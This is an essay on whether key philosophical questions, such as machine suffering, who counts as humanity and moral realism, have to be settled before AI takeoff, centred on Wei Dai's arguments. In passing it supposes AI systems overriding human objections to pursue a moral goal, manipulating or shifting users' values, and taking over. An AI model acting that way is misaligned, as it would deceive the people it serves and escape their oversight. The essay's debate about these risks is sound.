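Muehlhauser made an early version of the argument in a draft for a book called *Ethics and Superintelligence*. He pointed out that only 66 years separated the Wright brothers' first flight from the first Moon landing, while philosophers have worked on the core problems of ethics and metaphysics for millennia without agreeing. He warned that humanity might go extinct if some of these problems were still unsolved in two centuries.

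Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discuss a proposal to make an AI system want what people want before it improves beyond their ability to control it. But people can't easily specify what they want. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, also ask how to prepare for a time when humans no longer steer the future.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the problem "philosophy with a deadline" and recommended working on the questions where timing matters. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to the book's last chapter, explains his reasoning. A discovery makes an answer available earlier than it would otherwise have been, but for many questions in mathematics and philosophy an early answer has little value, and later people or machines will probably be better able to find it. The questions where timing matters may include those about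 minds and values, but presumably not whether numbers exist.

### Which machines can suffer?

If AI systems can suffer, the number of victims could be enormous. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that one company's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. If these were copies of the same model doing similar work, presumably all of them or none of them could suffer, so a wrong judgment would apply to millions at once.

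A mistake about whether AI can suffer could be serious in either direction. If people wrongly decided that it can't, they might build an economy that depended on its suffering, and then have strong financial reasons not to reconsider. If they wrongly decided that it can, they might hesitate to switch off a dangerous system, or give resources and votes to machines with no interests of their own.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a program could suffer. If Lerchner is right that computation can only simulate experience, no program suffers. Functionalists think mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of, so in their view a program could suffer if it worked in the right way. Asking the system doesn't help much, because language models learn from human writing full of descriptions of feelings, and developers can train them to claim feelings or deny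 them.

The case for a deadline is strongest for this question, because a company can't undo past suffering by changing its policy later.

### Who counts as "us"?

Warnings about AI often mention risks to "humanity" or to "us". Sauchelli observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that writers rarely explain who these words include, and that the answer depends on what a person is.

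According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which survives as long as enough of its memories, plans, character or other mental features continue. If animalism is true, an upload (a working copy of someone's brain in software) isn't the original person, so anyone whose body is destroyed during the copying dies. On some versions of the psychological approach, that person survives as the upload.

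A definition limited to *Homo sapiens* may be too narrow. If our descendants evolved into another species but still spoke some of our languages and enjoyed our music, few people would say we had gone extinct. Sauchelli therefore considers a broader form of animalism, which also includes organisms related to us in the right way.

| View of what we are | Descendants of another species | Uploads | Digital superintelligence |
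|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No |
| *Homo sapiens* and suitably related organisms | Yes | No | No |
| Minds that need living tissue | Yes, if their minds are similar enough | No | No |
| Minds that can run on any suitable hardware | Yes, if their minds are similar enough | Yes | Possibly |

Even the broader form of animalism implies that humanity could go extinct while everyone kept their memories and friendships. This would happen if environmental damage forced everyone to replace their bodies gradually with artificial parts, until only the nervous system or the upper part of the brain was left. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and suggests that the psychological approach would suit them better. But that approach adds a new danger, because an event that cut everyone off from their memories might end humanity even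 if their bodies stayed alive.

If minds can run on any suitable hardware, a superintelligence with the right mental states might count as part of humanity. A future in which only such systems remained might then not count as human extinction, though it would still be a catastrophe if they had killed everyone else. Sauchelli doubts that today's kind of AI could qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness. He adds that AI might deserve moral consideration anyway, as some animals do without being part of humanity.

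Whether a person survives being uploaded is a less urgent question than whether machines suffer, because anyone in doubt could decline the procedure. It would become urgent if a government planned to save its population by uploading them. The question of who counts as "us" could become urgent much sooner if a developer gave a powerful AI system the goal of protecting humanity without specifying who that included.

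### Is there a moral truth to find?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths that almost nobody accepts today. Otherwise, there may be nothing to discover beyond what people value, or would value after careful thought, and the result will depend on whose values count.

These possibilities suggest different goals for an AI system. Suppose long reflection showed that wild animal suffering outweighed everything humans care about. A system built to do what is morally right might then rebuild every ecosystem on Earth over human objections, while one built to do what people would want on reflection would do so only if they would want that.

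The stakes could be very high even if humanity survives. In an online comment, Dai quotes an account of the philosopher William MacAskill's views that says he expects a surviving humanity to achieve only 5–10% of the future's possible value. This estimate depends on a scale of value that many people would dispute, but it helps explain why some philosophers think survival isn't enough.

### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

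Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has developed the deadline argument furthest. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for people. He originally saw three ways for AI to go well in this respect, and later added two that other people had suggested:

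1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. They then program that understanding into AI, which solves the problems itself.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before humanity settles space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
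5. AI systems accept correction from their users. Some users care about philosophy, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers.

Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on each path, given competition between developers, the difficulty of global agreements and the weaknesses of human judgement. The last path, for example, requires that enough users care, that their AI systems protect them, that they get their fair share, and that ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all four would be only about 41%.

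One reader objected that a list like this may only show a lack of imagination. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, became extraordinarily accurate even though physicists never fully repaired its mathematical foundations, and AI safety might progress in the same way. Dai replied that a long, unsuccessful search for an easy approach is some evidence that the problem is hard. He also accepted a significant chance that philosophy good enough for a fairly good future won't be so difficult, but he wouldn't want to rely on it.

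#### Why philosophy is slow

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Philosophy may work on almost any problem, but very slowly. He compares it to a theoretical computer, described by Schmidhuber, that can keep revising its answer. If the computer solves a problem, it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer can never be sure that it won't revise that answer again.

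Philosophers can always add another argument to a dispute, unlike mathematicians, who can end one with a proof. If an argument attracts three replies and each reply attracts three more, the tenth round will contain 59,049 replies. Nobody knows how many rounds a given question needs, and philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach opposite conclusions.

Philosophy has made its clearest progress by producing faster methods, such as those of logic and science. Dai hopes metaphilosophy could produce a faster method for philosophy itself. A critic of Dai's later essay *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the idea "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing metaphilosophy. It is also hard to see how people could recognise a correct method for answering moral questions without already knowing a good deal about the answers. Dai considers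 success unlikely, but thinks it would be valuable enough to justify trying.

### Could people leave the questions to wiser machines?

Bostrom's alternative is indirect normativity, in which people give an AI system a procedure for answering moral questions instead of the answers themselves. A superintelligence would probably be right more often than its designers, so they should leave as much of the thinking to it as they can.

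In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a procedure of this kind, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those wishes agreed. In his example, a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B.

Under this approach, people would not have to settle most questions before takeoff, but they would still have to choose the procedure, including whose wishes to include and what to do when those wishes conflict. Leaving out machines that can suffer could make their exclusion permanent, while including them as equals might let whoever ran the most copies control the result.

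Designers could prepare for some of these uncertainties. Bostrom also considered telling an AI to do what is morally right, with a fallback if it concluded that there was no moral truth, such as following humanity's extrapolated wishes or shutting itself down. The designers wouldn't have to know whether moral realism was true, but they would have to trust the AI to judge this correctly.

Dai worries about an AI system's ability to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The system needs this ability to extrapolate someone's wishes, because otherwise it might predict the opinions that person would hold after being misled by clever rhetoric.

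### Will AI be good at philosophy?

Dai expects AI to do worse in fields where answers are hard to check. Training usually needs either a vast amount of data or quick, cheap feedback, and he thinks philosophy and long-range strategy lack these. AI might therefore speed up mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy. Dai adds that AI could even slow philosophy down, by becoming better at persuading people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must fall dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

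Others expect AI to learn philosophy from existing writing. A writer of an AI safety newsletter suggested in reply to Dai's 2019 essay that philosophy might even be easier to automate than science, because so much of it is online and it needs no experiments. Dai answered that the scientific and engineering literature is probably at least ten times larger and, more importantly, that experiments can correct a mistaken scientific theory, while philosophy has no equivalent.

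The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the most detailed case for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, the blogger expects AI to get closer to the answers than humans do. Humans acquired some philosophical skill as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution never selected for it, and AI might do the same. Developers could also train AI for that skill directly.

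The essay includes two proposals for doing so:

- Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the conclusions. The best systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write.
- Developers build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They test these systems on questions with checkable answers, then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog credits this plan to the researcher Carl Shulman.

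Both proposals would probably remove a lot of bad reasoning, but neither gives a complete way to check the conclusions. If graders slightly prefer confident writing to careful writing, each generation of AI may strengthen that preference. In Shulman's plan, two systems might forecast elections and chemical reactions equally well but disagree about whether insects matter morally, and the tests would give no reason to trust one over the other. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough if a system starts with the wrong intuitions, and suggests looking for conclusions that different systems agree on. That agreement is weaker evidence because the systems all learned from much the same human writing.

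#### Would people notice the failures?

Some of Dai's critics think people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't let it make important decisions, just as nobody would rely on an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. This is convincing for obvious failures, such as an AI contradicting itself or misunderstanding a famous argument. A well-argued mistake would be much harder to notice. One reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog predicted that a superintelligence will reject moral realism and that philosophers will refuse to accept this. If that happened, it would be very hard to tell who was wrong.

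Dai has also considered the opposite possibility, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But producing arguments faster helps only if somebody can judge them. So far, AI has advanced fastest on work that computers can check, which gives some support to Dai's worry that philosophy will fall behind science but doesn't show that the gap will last.

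AI doesn't have to match an ideal philosopher to be useful, though. The people who would otherwise make these decisions are mostly politicians and executives, and a moderately good philosophical adviser could be an improvement. Dai points out that different systems might advise different leaders very differently, so a lot would depend on which adviser each leader chose.

### Can people keep their options open?

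Philosophers call the pause in Dai's fourth path a long reflection. Dai got the idea of one lasting thousands or millions of years from an interview with MacAskill, and thinks it fairly likely that at least a century would be necessary. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends something similar in 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*. He argues that if there is a good chance that people today misunderstand their situation, they can at least leave these questions to later generations with more time and knowledge.

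Waiting for answers would be difficult because every powerful country would have to give up, for generations, technologies that could put it ahead of its rivals. Whoever enforced the agreement would need a great deal of power for a very long time, which is itself a kind of lock-in. The wait would also delay medical cures.

Even a long reflection might not produce agreement. Dai observes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that they often adopt moral views partly to gain status. The outcome could also depend on which rules of debate people chose.

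A less demanding option is to build AI systems that accept correction, so that nothing they do has to be final. The newsletter writer was most optimistic about this approach, because people who cared about philosophy could use such AI to work on the hard questions gradually. Dai replied that AI might change its users' values, by accident or because someone wanted it to. If the world were changing quickly, an AI system would have to ask its users about many unfamiliar choices, and the questions themselves could influence the users.

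The newsletter writer answered that careful users would ask the AI to avoid corrupting their values, and that it could hold back risky questions until they understood the problem better. Dai was not convinced that caution would be enough, since people can want to be careful without knowing how. Competition would also push companies to give ordinary users what they ask for, careful or not. If AI instead obeyed only the companies, they would gain enormous power, which could corrupt them too.

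In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Wei Dai argued that an AI meant to take over the universe and make the best use of it would need a full solution to moral philosophy. An AI that people can still correct could start without one. Dai is right that people may give an obedient AI unwise instructions, but mistakes would be easier to correct than if the AI had a fixed moral theory.

### What if takeoff is slow, or never happens?

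A fast takeoff would make the deadline argument most urgent, but it would also give people the least chance of meeting the deadline. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and philosophers are very unlikely to have settled questions by then that have been open for more than two thousand years. If takeoff took several decades, philosophers still might not settle them, but governments would have time to try different policies and correct their mistakes.

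If technology sped up while philosophy kept its usual pace, new moral choices would arrive faster than people could think them through. Speeding up only work with checkable answers would therefore make Dai's problem worse. The gap between technology and philosophy would grow more slowly if both sped up equally, although laws and public opinion might still fall behind.

If recursive self-improvement dies out near the human level, parts of the argument survive:

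| Question | If takeoff takes months | If RSI dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines can suffer? | Companies could create vast numbers of new minds before anyone understood them | Still urgent, because companies could run millions of human-level systems |
| Does an upload survive? | Could become a practical question soon | Probably stays distant |
| Who counts as "us"? | Matters if an AI system has to protect humanity | Matters mainly for laws and rights |
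| Is there a moral truth? | Matters if anyone gives AI a permanent goal | Can mostly wait |

Lock-in would also remain possible, since a government could use human-level AI to suppress its opponents. Dai told the newsletter writer that he would worry even if AI didn't exist, because he thinks people often judge badly in unfamiliar situations, and any technological progress can create them. But he thought moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up without AI.

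### Settling a question and preparing for both answers

Settling a question means finding an answer reliable enough that people can stop planning for the alternatives. People can prepare in far less time by choosing actions that would be acceptable under several answers, and most of the urgent decisions require only this preparation.

If there is a 5% chance that an AI system can suffer, a precaution is worth taking when the suffering it would prevent is more than 20 times as bad as the precaution's drawbacks. For example, a company could avoid training methods that would be cruel if the system had feelings, without deciding whether it has them. Precautions that weaken control over AI, such as a ban on switching it off, would have to meet a much higher standard because they could endanger everyone.

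Similarly, a government could allow uploading without treating it as a replacement for keeping people alive, and developers could avoid giving any AI system a goal that nobody can change. None of these policies requires an answer about personal identity or moral truth.

Preparation still requires some philosophy. Someone has to choose the 5%, and there is no agreed way to compare a machine's suffering with a company's costs or to weigh one moral theory against another. Some choices also can't be postponed, because a company that puts off deciding whether to create millions of possible minds will still either create them or not in the meantime. But people already make medical and environmental decisions under this sort of disagreement, so requiring settled answers before takeoff would set a standard that those decisions don't meet.

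Dai would rather pause AI development now and use the time to improve AI's philosophical competence, or even to solve metaphilosophy. Another participant in the discussion estimated that a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful later, once AI was capable enough to help. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one could make a later one easier by creating the institutions for it. He accepted that the best time is unclear if the world is willing to pause only once, and briefly. A late pause would be much less useful if AI was still poor at philosophy by then, so testing and improving AI's philosophical ability is worthwhile whether the pause comes early or late.
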